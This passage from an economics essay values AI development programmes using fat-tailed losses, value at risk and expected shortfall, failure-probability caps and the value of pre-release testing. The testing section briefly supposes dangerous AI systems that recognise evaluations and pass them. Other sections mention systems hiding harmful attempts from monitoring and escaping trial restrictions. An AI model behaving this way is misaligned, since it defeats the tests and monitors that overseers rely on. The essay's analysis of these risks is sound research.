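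5. Far out in the tail, the probability shrinks as a power of the fall in log C, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value is infinite, however many observations there are.

Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything it has now to secure a little more consumption in the future.

The same mathematics applies to L without any assumption about risk aversion. Estimates of L differ by factors of ten, so an analyst might reasonably assume that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the analyst starts without a firm view of the curve's spread and has to learn it from a finite number of cases, the expected loss in dollars is infinite.

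To keep the expected value finite, Weitzman set a floor under consumption and tied it to the value of civilisation per person, λ, measured in years of consumption. When η is 2, the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + λ) of today's consumption. A λ of 100, roughly the value of one statistical life, puts the floor at about 1 percent, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1 percent. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much at the higher floor as it is today, and about a million times as much at the lower one. The expected value still rises without limit as λ rises.

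### Two replies

The economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but argued that it rests on special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10tn. Under Weitzman's original formula for the value of consumption, society should pay that sum no matter how small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so the value of avoiding disaster must be finite.

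Nordhaus also tested whether economic collapses have tails fat enough to make the expected loss of welfare infinite. In his simplified version, this happens only if η is at least one more than the tail exponent of falls in consumption. Using output as a proxy for consumption, he took ten-year declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found an exponent of about 4.2, so η would have to be above 5. Economists commonly use values between 1.5 and 4. But for falls of more than 70 percent the exponent was only about 2.4, so an η of 3.4 would be enough. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and the most extreme points all came from Liberia. The countries in the data could also trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

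He also argued that evidence can bound the uncertain quantity. For example, ice cores suggest that each doubling of carbon dioxide causes at most about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had already replied that damage can be unbounded even if temperature is not. Valuers of AI programmes don't have evidence comparable to the ice cores.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also objects to assuming that an extra unit of consumption is infinitely valuable when consumption is zero. If that value has any upper limit, the expected benefit of preventing warming is finite, and a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. He compares two distributions that both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. If the value of an extra unit stops rising at 5°C, his formulas give an expected value of 10.4 times today's for the thin tail and 7.9 times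 for the fat one, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely. If it stops rising at 15°C, the fat tail gives the higher value, 17.0 times today's compared with 13.0 for the thin one.

In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) generally finds that limiting warming is worth less than 2 percent of consumption to society. But he fitted thin-tailed distributions, so his estimates can't show that fat tails are unimportant. His argument that possible catastrophes compete for the same money is harder to answer. If twelve of them each seemed to justify spending 10 percent of GDP, society couldn't spend 120 percent, so it would have to spend less on each.

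Nordhaus and Pindyck give good reasons to reject the infinity, and with it the conclusion that society should spend nearly everything on prevention. But those reasons don't refute Weitzman's warning that removing the infinity leaves a large number whose exact value depends on bounds nobody really understands. Pindyck's example supports the warning, since moving the limit from 5°C to 15°C reverses the comparison. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

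Pindyck also argues that society should act on a near-existential threat, whatever the shape of the tail, if the threat is not totally improbable and society can do something about it. For a programme with a hazard of several percent a year and losses in the trillions, the break-even line gives a clear answer without further analysis of the tail.

### What a valuer can do

The simplest remedy is to report the result at several caps, as in the table above. Nordhaus suggests a similar test for building codes near an earthquake fault. Planners work out how far from the fault to build if they ignore earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeat this for once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. They can use the distance if it settles, but if it keeps growing, they should say that the tail is determining the answer. For the example programme at a 1 percent hazard, the expected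 NPV changes in size but keeps the same sign up to a cap of $1,000tn.

A valuer can also solve for the cap on losses at which the programme breaks even. With an exponent of 0.7, that cap is about $23tn at a 5 percent hazard, $1,250tn at 2 percent and $16,000tn at 1 percent. The board can then judge whether a failure could do more damage than that, without naming the worst possible loss. Lowering the exponent to 0.55 reduces the break-even cap for a 1 percent hazard to about $270tn.

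Break-even losses are easier to judge when expressed in lives. At low hazards, the programme breaks even at about $3.5bn of expected harm in each earning year. At $10m per death, that is 350 expected deaths a year. A government that would not accept 350 expected deaths a year in return for the programme's income should not approve it on the basis of a positive expected NPV.

The remaining option is to value the worst outcomes separately. At a 1 percent hazard and an exponent of 0.7, the valuer could report an expected NPV of +$6.5bn, counting losses up to $1tn, and a chance of about 1 in 4,300 that the programme causes a larger loss. Trout and colleagues propose a similar division for insurance, with ordinary cover for most AI losses and special arrangements for the largest, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds or a government guarantee. Valuing the worst outcomes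 separately avoids adding a well-supported number to a guess, but a board that considers only the +$6.5bn is in effect capping the loss at $1tn.

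## What do value at risk, expected shortfall and risk limits add?

With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a loss of $1tn, the example programme has an expected NPV of $5.4bn, the same as an investment certain to gain that amount. But the programme has a 0.3 percent chance of losing between $549bn and $846bn in today's money, which would bankrupt almost any company that had to pay it.

The average hides this because gains in some outcomes offset losses in others, but a bankrupt developer never collects the later gains. A developer that ran fifty such programmes in sequence would have a 14 percent chance of at least one safety failure, and the first failure could stop it from running the rest. Risk measures describe the bad outcomes separately from the average, and risk limits rule out programmes in which those outcomes are too likely.

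### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability α, called the confidence level:

VaR = the smallest z for which P(loss ≤ z) ≥ α

The valuer applies it by listing every outcome with its probability and its loss in today's money. The list is short for the example programme, which has a hazard of 0.1 percent and an L of $1tn.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss today ($bn) |
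|---|---|---|
| Safety failure in year 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 0.06% each | 846, 760, 683, 613 or 549 |
| Scale-up fails | 20% | 19.1 |
| Research fails | 20% | 10 |
| Five years of income, no failure | 59.7% | −22.3 (a gain) |

The five kinds of safety failure have a combined probability of 0.3 percent. VaR at 99 percent confidence excludes the worst 1 percent of outcomes, which include all five kinds of failure, so the VaR is $19bn, the money spent if scale-up fails. It would still be $19bn if L were $100bn or $10tn.

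At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of a safety failure is 2.9 percent. The worst 1 percent of outcomes no longer covers every failure, and the VaR rises to $760bn. With L at $1tn, VaR jumps from $19bn to $549bn when the hazard rises from 0.33 to 0.34 percent a year, a difference in hazard that no expert could detect.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, criticise VaR because it doesn't show how large losses beyond the threshold could be, and because it can jump when the confidence level rises slightly. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, moving from 99.7 to 99.8 percent confidence raises the programme's VaR from $19bn to $613bn.

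### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1 percent. Finance writers also call it conditional value at risk. When outcomes come in lumps, as they do in the table above, the worst 1 percent may include only part of a lump. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the formula for this case:

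Expected shortfall = w × VaR + (1 − w) × (average loss beyond VaR)

w = [P(loss ≤ VaR) − α] ÷ (1 − α)

Safety failures make up 30 percent of the programme's worst 1 percent of outcomes, with an average loss of $690bn. Failed scale-ups, which lose $19bn each, make up the other 70 percent. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 690, or about $220bn. Averaging only the losses above VaR would give $690bn. Averaging every loss at or above VaR would give $29bn, because it would count all the failed scale-ups, including those outside the worst 1 percent.

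| Hazard per earning year | L | VaR at 99% | Expected shortfall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100bn | $19bn | $34bn |
| 0.1% | $1tn | $19bn | $220bn |
| 0.1% | $10tn | $19bn | $2.1tn |
| 1% | $100bn | $84bn | $95bn |
| 1% | $1tn | $760bn | $812bn |
| 1% | $10tn | $7.5tn | $8.0tn |

Expected shortfall depends on L in every row, and it does not jump as VaR does. Where VaR rises from $19bn to $549bn, expected shortfall rises from $680bn to $693bn.

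There is a second way to calculate it, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

Expected shortfall = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(loss − c, 0)] ÷ (1 − α) }

We can think of c as a reserve that the developer sets aside now. At 99 percent confidence, the developer also pays a charge of $100 for each dollar by which losses are expected to exceed c. For this programme, the reserve and the charge add up to $789bn with no reserve and $277bn with a reserve of $100bn. The total is lowest with a reserve of $19bn, which is the VaR, and that lowest total, $220bn, is the expected shortfall. The formula is useful because a computer can search for the best c and the best plan at the same time. A developer comparing thousands of combinations of safeguards and release dates can minimise expected shortfall with standard methods, whereas VaR is much harder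 to minimise.

### What makes a risk measure coherent

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a sensible measure should meet, and called a measure that meets them all coherent:

- **Monotonicity:** if one project loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- **Cash:** adding a certain $1m to a project lowers its risk by $1m.
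- **Scale:** doubling every gain and loss doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two projects together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose a developer runs two independent copies of the example programme, each with a hazard of 0.2 percent and L at $1tn. Each copy has a 0.6 percent chance of a safety failure and a VaR of $19bn, so the two VaRs sum to $38bn. But the chance that at least one copy fails is 1.2 percent, and the VaR of the pair is about $570bn. A company that set a VaR limit for each division could therefore find every division within its limit while the group as a whole exceeded the risk the company allowed. Expected shortfall meets all four conditions. It is $420bn for each copy and about $714bn for the pair, which is less than the $840bn sum.

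Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, defend VaR against this criticism by proving that it is subadditive far enough into the tail whenever the tail exponent is above 1. They note that most financial assets have exponents between 3 and 5. VaR's lack of subadditivity therefore seldom matters for a bank's ordinary holdings.

The exceptions that Daníelsson and colleagues identify, however, fit a safety failure fairly well. One is an asset that hardly moves for years and then jumps, like a currency whose government holds its exchange rate fixed until a sudden devaluation. In their example, an asset with a 0.9 percent chance of an extra loss of 10 has a 99 percent VaR of only 3.1, because the chance of the shock is just below the 1 percent cutoff. An investor who splits the same money between two such assets, with independent shocks, has a VaR of 4.9. The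 other exception is a tail so fat that the average loss is infinite. By their approximation, two independent losses with a tail exponent of 0.7 have a combined VaR about 35 percent higher than the sum of their separate VaRs. They say that such cases are easy to recognise and need special treatment.

### When the tail is a guess

Expected shortfall needs a finite average loss, which Rockafellar and Uryasev assume. At 99 percent confidence, it averages the losses in the worst 1 percent of outcomes. If a fat tail makes the overall average infinite, this average is infinite too, because the infinity comes entirely from the worst outcomes. Raising the confidence level to 99.9 percent doesn't help, because it only discards more outcomes that contribute a finite amount.

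A cap on losses makes expected shortfall finite, but its value then depends heavily on the cap. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, a smallest loss of $1bn and an exponent of 0.7, the programme's expected shortfall is $21bn if losses are capped at $1tn, $48bn at $1,000tn and $131bn at $80,000tn. With the $1,000tn cap, lowering the exponent to 0.55, the figure for nuclear accidents, triples expected shortfall to $144bn. VaR is $19bn in all four cases.

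Sarykalin and colleagues count this stability as a possible advantage of VaR. Because VaR excludes the part of the distribution that can only be estimated poorly, it can perform better than expected shortfall when the model of the tail is wrong. That is a fair point about a share portfolio, where most of the risk is in the part the analyst can estimate. For an AI programme, the poorly estimated part is the reason for measuring the risk at all, and the $19bn figure is stable only because it leaves out the safety failure.

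Another response is to calculate expected shortfall under every distribution that the valuer considers possible and report the highest:

Worst-case expected shortfall = the maximum, over all distributions P in the set, of expected shortfall under P

If the hazard could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percent and the loss from a failure, L, anywhere from $100bn to $1tn, the programme's expected shortfall runs from $34bn to a worst case of $812bn. The set of possible distributions can also leave their shape open. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent and the valuer trusts an average loss of $100bn but nothing else about L. If every failure costs exactly $100bn, expected shortfall is $95bn. In the worst case, nearly all failures are harmless and a very rare one is enormous, and expected shortfall rises to about $222bn. VaR falls in the same case, from $84bn to $19bn.

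The idea is closer to ordinary expected shortfall than it looks. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent risk measure is the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions, so scenario-based methods can produce all of them. For expected shortfall at 99 percent, the set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 100 times its original probability. The measure therefore raises the programme's 0.3 percent chance of a safety failure to 30 percent. This is a severe test of the stated odds, but a failure that the analyst omitted still has a probability of zero, so the measure offers no protection against it.

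The choice of set determines the result. A narrow set brings back the false precision that the method was supposed to remove, and a set that allows an unlimited average loss gives an infinite result. The method also doesn't account for how plausible the worst case is, and neither do maxmin and other rules for choosing without probabilities.

### Capping the chance of failure

A board or a regulator can also set a limit in advance and choose the most valuable plan that respects it:

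maximise expected NPV, subject to P(safety failure in a year) ≤ p

Suppose the developer of the example programme can buy safeguards that lower the hazard but slow the system and reduce its income. The developer expects a failure to cost it $20bn, since others would bear the rest of the loss.

| Version | Income a year | Hazard | Expected NPV to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | $12bn | 1% | +$6.4bn |
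| Moderate safeguards | $11bn | 0.1% | +$5.4bn |
| Heavy safeguards | $9bn | 0.01% | +$1.3bn |

Without a cap, the company picks the light safeguards. A cap of 0.1 percent makes it switch to the moderate ones, which costs $1.1bn, and a cap of 0.01 percent makes it switch to the heavy ones, which costs a further $4.0bn. The regulator can apply either cap without a figure for L.

As Sarykalin and colleagues point out, a limit on VaR is equivalent to a cap on the probability of exceeding a given loss. A cap on the chance of failure therefore has the same weakness as VaR. It ignores the size of the loss, so a failure that costs $100bn counts the same as one that costs $10tn.

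Some regulators deal with this by requiring larger accidents to be less probable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which considers how limits in other industries might carry over to the most advanced AI systems, cites the Dutch nuclear rule. The rule limits the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths to 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in a billion for a thousand, so an accident a hundred times larger must be ten thousand times rarer. If deaths from AI failures followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, an accident a hundred times larger would be only 25 times rarer. The probability of a large enough accident would then exceed the Dutch limit, however low the hazard, unless something bounded the number of deaths.

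The chance of a safety failure also depends on when it is calculated. At a hazard of 0.3 percent a year, the example programme's chance is 0.9 percent at the start, when there is a 40 percent chance that it will never operate, and 1.5 percent once research and scale-up have succeeded. The programme could therefore meet a 1 percent lifetime cap when the board approved it and breach the cap on the day of release, although nobody had learned anything new about the hazard. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, give the arrival of information between periods as one reason why risk over several periods needs its own treatment. A cap on each year of operation avoids the problem.

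### The aviation standard

The best-known cap on failure probability comes from aviation. Since 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration has held that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Murray and colleagues convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

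At the same rate, a single AI system that runs day and night has a yearly hazard of about 0.0009 percent. The example programme would then break even if a failure caused a loss of about $416tn, so it would be worth running for almost any possible loss short of human extinction.

It is less clear what should count as a flight-hour. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of the system and each could fail independently at the permitted rate, the yearly hazard is 0.9 percent, close to the level at which the programme breaks even if a failure would cost $337bn. With a million copies, nearly nine failures a year would be expected. An aviation regulator can accept a limit per aircraft because one crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground. A cap for AI would have to cover all the copies together, and probably all the developers too, since ten companies that each reached a cap of 0.1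 percent a year would create a total risk of about 1 percent a year.

Limits on the risk to one person carry over to AI even less well. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI system with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would be at the edge of broadly acceptable by that test. Regulators use separate limits for accidents that kill many people, but in a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Anyone copying a limit from another industry would therefore still have to choose among values that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

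### Who sets the cap, and who checks it

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set risk thresholds, because the harm falls largely on people outside the company. Regulators have better incentives than a developer and more legitimacy to decide how much risk those people must accept. Where no regulator has acted, Koessler and colleagues think companies should set the thresholds themselves.

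Hardly anybody has put a number on the acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and several have since published safety frameworks. Jackson and colleagues find that these thresholds are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do. A typical one refers to "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon, but doesn't give a probability that anyone will use it.

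A large advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company or regulator first state how much risk is too much. Analysts would then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that level without further safeguards, and the developer would use those capabilities as its everyday trigger for action. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would let the risk threshold inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded it might have to run deeper tests or notify its board or regulator, who could have a veto.

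Showing that a programme complies with a numerical cap is much harder than setting the cap. To demonstrate the aviation rate with 95 percent confidence from operating experience alone, a single system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Aircraft makers can argue from the known failure rates of parts, but an AI developer would have to rely on a probability tree, which may be missing branches or overlook causes that several failures share. Five years without a failure wouldn't show compliance, and a single failure could be bad luck at a permitted level of risk.

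A cap also gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate. Risk models depend heavily on judgement, so a company that needs an estimate below 0.1 percent may find a way to justify 0.09. Koessler and colleagues suggest several defences. The developer could set out its reasoning in a structured safety case, a regulator could check it or make its own estimate, and outside assessors could take part. The company could also give each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that nobody estimating one step knows which answer would bring the total under the cap. These measures make it harder to manipulate the result, but honest assessors can still be wrong by a factor of ten. A cautious regulator would therefore apply the cap to the upper end of the estimated range instead of the middle, and would reject some safe programmes by doing so.

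Risk limits also have to specify which harms count. For a risk that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that the AI system causes. It is then unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. If it does, each developer can make its own contribution look small by pointing to the others' recklessness. The time limit matters too, because a cap on harm within twelve months would miss harm from a weapon that took three years to build.

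### The benefits a cap gives up

Economists tend to object that caps are set without regard to their cost. In the example, tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 percent gives up $4.1bn of expected NPV before counting any harm, which is worthwhile only if a failure would cost more than about $2.2tn. A regulator that chose the tighter cap would be making an unstated judgement about L, and someone who put L at $500bn could reasonably call the rule wasteful. A fixed cap also treats a system that writes advertisements the same as one that discovers medicines. It can delay development too, as a ceiling of 1 percent a month would if developers had to pause to stay under it.

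Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should be considered when setting the threshold, even if nobody may later cite them to justify exceeding it. The maritime industry did something similar when it used airlines' revenues to estimate how much benefit society requires for each expected death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue may be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because it could leave out much of the value of a scientific advance.

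Many industries use two thresholds instead of a single cap. Above the upper one, the activity can't go ahead, whatever its value or the cost of making it safer. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. This requirement also addresses a weakness of a single cap, under which a developer with a hazard of 0.09 percent has no reason to buy a cheap safeguard that would reduce it to 0.01 percent. Critics say the principle is vague and can encourage excessive caution.

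The objection about lost benefits is strongest when the same people receive the benefits and bear the risk, since they might accept more danger for a larger gain. It is weaker when a company keeps the income and other people face the harm. A positive expected NPV doesn't compensate those people, and a cap at least limits the risk the developer can impose on them without their agreement.

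## What is it worth to test, pause or stop part-way?

The break-even line and the caps on risk are both based on a single decision to start the programme, after which the developer carries on until the income ends or the system fails. In practice, the developer can stop at any stage. In the example, it already stops if research or scale-up fails, but it could also build the system, discover that it is dangerous and never release it. The value of this last option depends on how much the developer can learn before release, how long that takes and what rivals do in the meantime.

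### A test before release

Suppose a failure would cost $1tn, and the developer gives an 80 percent chance to a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a 20 percent chance to 3 percent. Call the first kind of system safe and the second dangerous, although neither is harmless. Once both stages have succeeded, releasing a safe system is worth $37.8bn in today's money, after subtracting the expected harm, and releasing a dangerous one is worth −$59.9bn. If the developer cannot tell them apart and releases whatever it builds,

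Expected NPV = 0.6 × (0.8 × 37.8 − 0.2 × 59.9) − 17.27 = −$6.3bn

A perfect test before release would let the developer withhold every dangerous system. The $59.9bn loss would fall to zero, and the programme would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 37.8 − 17.27, or about +$0.9bn.

The value of information is the increase in expected value from learning something before making a decision. The perfect test is worth $7.2bn to a developer that would run the programme without it, but only $0.9bn to one that is free to decline, because that developer would otherwise decline and lose nothing.

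A test is also worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If L were below about $388bn, even the dangerous system would earn more than its expected harm, so the developer would release it even if it failed the test. A company that expects others to bear most of the damage may be in this position.

An earlier test result saves more money. If the perfect test were possible before scale-up, the developer could avoid paying to scale up a dangerous system, and the programme would be worth +$2.3bn. If the test were possible before research began, the programme would be worth +$4.3bn. But the most informative tests usually need the finished system, and they take time. If the perfect test delayed all the income by six months, the delay would cancel nearly all of the $0.9bn. A one-year delay would make the programme worth −$0.8bn.

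### Why a positive value is not enough

After research and scale-up, the $17.27bn of expected costs no longer matters, because the developer can't recover what it has spent. Releasing the untested system is then worth $18.3bn on average. Release would therefore look worthwhile at the last review, even if the board should never have started the programme.

But the board could also wait. If a perfect answer were available in a year, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 37.8 ÷ 1.1, or $27.5bn, which is $9.2bn more than releasing at once. Someone who can learn more later should count losing that chance as a cost of any step that cannot be undone, even if they are not averse to risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land, and Claude Henry made it independently the same year. Replacing the unknown hazard with its average, here 0.68 percent, leaves out this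 cost and makes the irreversible step look better than it is.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the same idea for business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an investment holds something like a financial option, and it gives up the option when it invests. It should therefore invest only if the investment is worth at least its cost plus the value of waiting.

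Under the ordinary rule of accepting any positive NPV, the developer would release the system if the chance of its being dangerous was below 39 percent. If the developer could find out for certain in a year whether the system was dangerous, releasing it immediately would be best only if that chance was below about 5 percent.

The argument for waiting depends on both irreversibility and learning. A developer can usually switch off its own system after release, but it can't undo the harm or regain control over copies that others hold. If the developer learns nothing during a year of waiting, the wait only postpones the income.

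### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests miss some dangerous systems and reject some safe ones. Suppose the test passes 30 percent of dangerous systems and fails 10 percent of safe ones, and the developer releases only systems that pass.

| Test before release | Expected NPV |
|---|---|
| None | −$6.3bn |
| Passes 30% of dangerous systems, fails 10% of safe ones | −$3.1bn |
| Catches every dangerous system, fails 10% of safe ones | −$0.9bn |
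| Perfect | +$0.9bn |

The imperfect test recovers about half of the $6.3bn loss, so the programme still isn't worth starting. A perfect test would be worth $4.0bn more than the imperfect one, with missed dangers accounting for $2.2bn of the gap and false alarms for $1.8bn. A developer could therefore gain almost as much by investigating failed results carefully as by catching more dangerous systems.

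A test is worth less if some dangerous systems recognise it and pass. Suppose half of those that would have failed do so. The pass rate for dangerous systems then rises from 30 to 65 percent and the programme's value falls to −$5.6bn, so the test is worth $0.7bn to a committed developer instead of $3.2bn. If this pass rate rises above about 75 percent, the test is worth nothing, because so many of the failures would be false alarms that the developer would do better to release the system anyway.

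The damage is worse if the developer doesn't know this is happening. After a pass, it would calculate an 8 percent chance that the system is dangerous, when the correct figure is 15 percent. It would estimate the average hazard at 0.32 percent a year instead of 0.54 percent. A single test that the system cannot distinguish from real use may be worth more than many tests that it recognises as tests.

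### Does time teach, or does use?

Economists who study when to adopt a risky technology disagree about where information about its risks comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology will lead to one.

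In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others slowly, then faster as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology allows growth of 2.6 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

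If the technology allows 3.8 percent growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth calls for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. They find that private firms adopt too early because firms count only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this, as could a rule that bars use in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

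All of this depends on people learning at the same rate whether one sector or every sector uses the technology. If they do, they can learn by waiting and give up little. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a blog post on the paper, objects that early, selective use may help people learn.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) builds a model on that assumption. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if there is no adoption.

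Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90 percent of the first. Let μ be the chance that AI is harmful. A planner who can't learn adopts only if μ is below 25 percent. If adoption is reversible, a planner who learns from use can adopt fully, find out, and continue only if AI is harmless:

Value = (1 − 4μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ)

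This is positive for any μ below about 39 percent. Between 25 and 39 percent, the planner accepts an expected loss now in return for the information. (The threshold formula printed in Gans's manuscript gives a higher figure because it has a minus sign where his payoff requires a plus.)

If adoption can't be reversed, the chance to learn from use should lead a planner who starts out optimistic to adopt less, and one who starts out pessimistic to adopt more. When μ is 20 percent, a planner who can't learn adopts in full, while one who can should adopt only about 69 percent, in case the news is bad. When μ is 26 percent, a planner who can't learn adopts nothing, while one who can should adopt about 47 percent.

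Gans calls the opposing assumption "lab learning". He thinks it suits products such as drugs, which behave in use much as they did in testing, but suits AI less well when the harm depends on how people respond. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new types of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used those failures to design new tests.

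The harms Gans considers, however, are mostly job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which grow with use and can be met by a government response. When the harm is a catastrophic failure, a developer can learn from use without suffering the catastrophe only if warnings come first. A year without a failure would lower the example developer's estimated probability that its system is dangerous only from 20 to 19.5 percent. Stopped attempts to cause harm could provide earlier warnings. In the earlier probability tree, monitoring stopped 15 such attempts for every safety failure. At that ratio, a dangerous system would produce a stopped attempt in 45 percent of years and a safe one in 1.5 percent.

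A developer could release the system untested and shut it down at the end of the first year in which monitoring stopped an attempt. The programme would be worth about −$3.0bn, roughly the same as with the imperfect test. The chance of a dangerous system causing a $1tn failure over the five years would fall from 14 percent to 6 percent. The developer would get its information by exposing people to that 6 percent risk. The method would also fail if the system hid its attempts or if the first serious attempt succeeded.

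A limited trial lies between the two forms of learning. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require an experiment in a restricted setting, then use the results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. If the system might escape the restrictions, the trial would also carry some risk.

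### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Governments face the same choice about a whole industry. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to slow the most advanced developers: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and a cap on risk. Its example of a cap is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. If three companies each stayed at that limit, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. The group calls the threshold enormously high by aviation standards.

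*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (not to be confused with Gans), asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly cap and a limit on delay. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models stronger and safety research. The hazard in each month is

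(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × the fraction that safety knowledge leaves

A pause removes step hazard, the risk from advancing to a stronger model, but leaves state hazard, the risk from operating the current one. A month's pause helps only if the safety knowledge it produces reduces later hazard by more than the risk of waiting. With development at full speed and the usual effort on safety, a month's pause is worth most at the start of the period. After about month 16 it does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little later hazard left to prevent.

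The unknown quantity is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. In Gan's scenario, the strongest model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard without any safety research, so the developer must halve the hazard 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows a 12-month delay, so the developer has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the task takes more than 30 months and no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

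One policy that can keep them is "learn-then-replay". The developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original development path 12 months late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so work that would have needed half of it at the start needs only an eighth a year later. The rest goes to safety research, and customers receive nothing until month 30.

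| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Catastrophe risk | Five-year services given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| One year of learning, all spare computing power on safety | 69% of the assumed value | 8% | 13% |
| Cheapest version, 7.5 months of learning | 100% of the assumed value | 8% | 4.1% |

For each version of learn-then-replay, the table gives the risk at the productivity bound, Gan's term for the lowest productivity at which that version works. If research is as productive as assumed, the one-year version leaves a risk of only 2 percent. Between 57 and 69 percent, the paper doesn't establish whether any policy would work. Better evidence about safety research would have a direct money value, because a regulator that could rule out low productivity could allow the cheaper version.

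Gan doesn't convert catastrophe risk into money, but a valuer can make a rough comparison. Giving up 13 percent of five-year services to lower the risk from 75 to 8 percent is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be worse than losing about a fifth of those services. An irreversible loss of human control would easily meet that condition.

The result is only as good as its inputs, and the most important of them are judgments:

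- The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 18 months of development, the three companies and the year of permitted delay. It offered the first three "for the sake of example".
- It also judged that a system of risk assessments and caps could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and works out the productivity of safety research from it. A related paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calls that step a modelling assumption.
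- Gan chose illustrative values for the growth of computing power, its division between uses and the returns to research.

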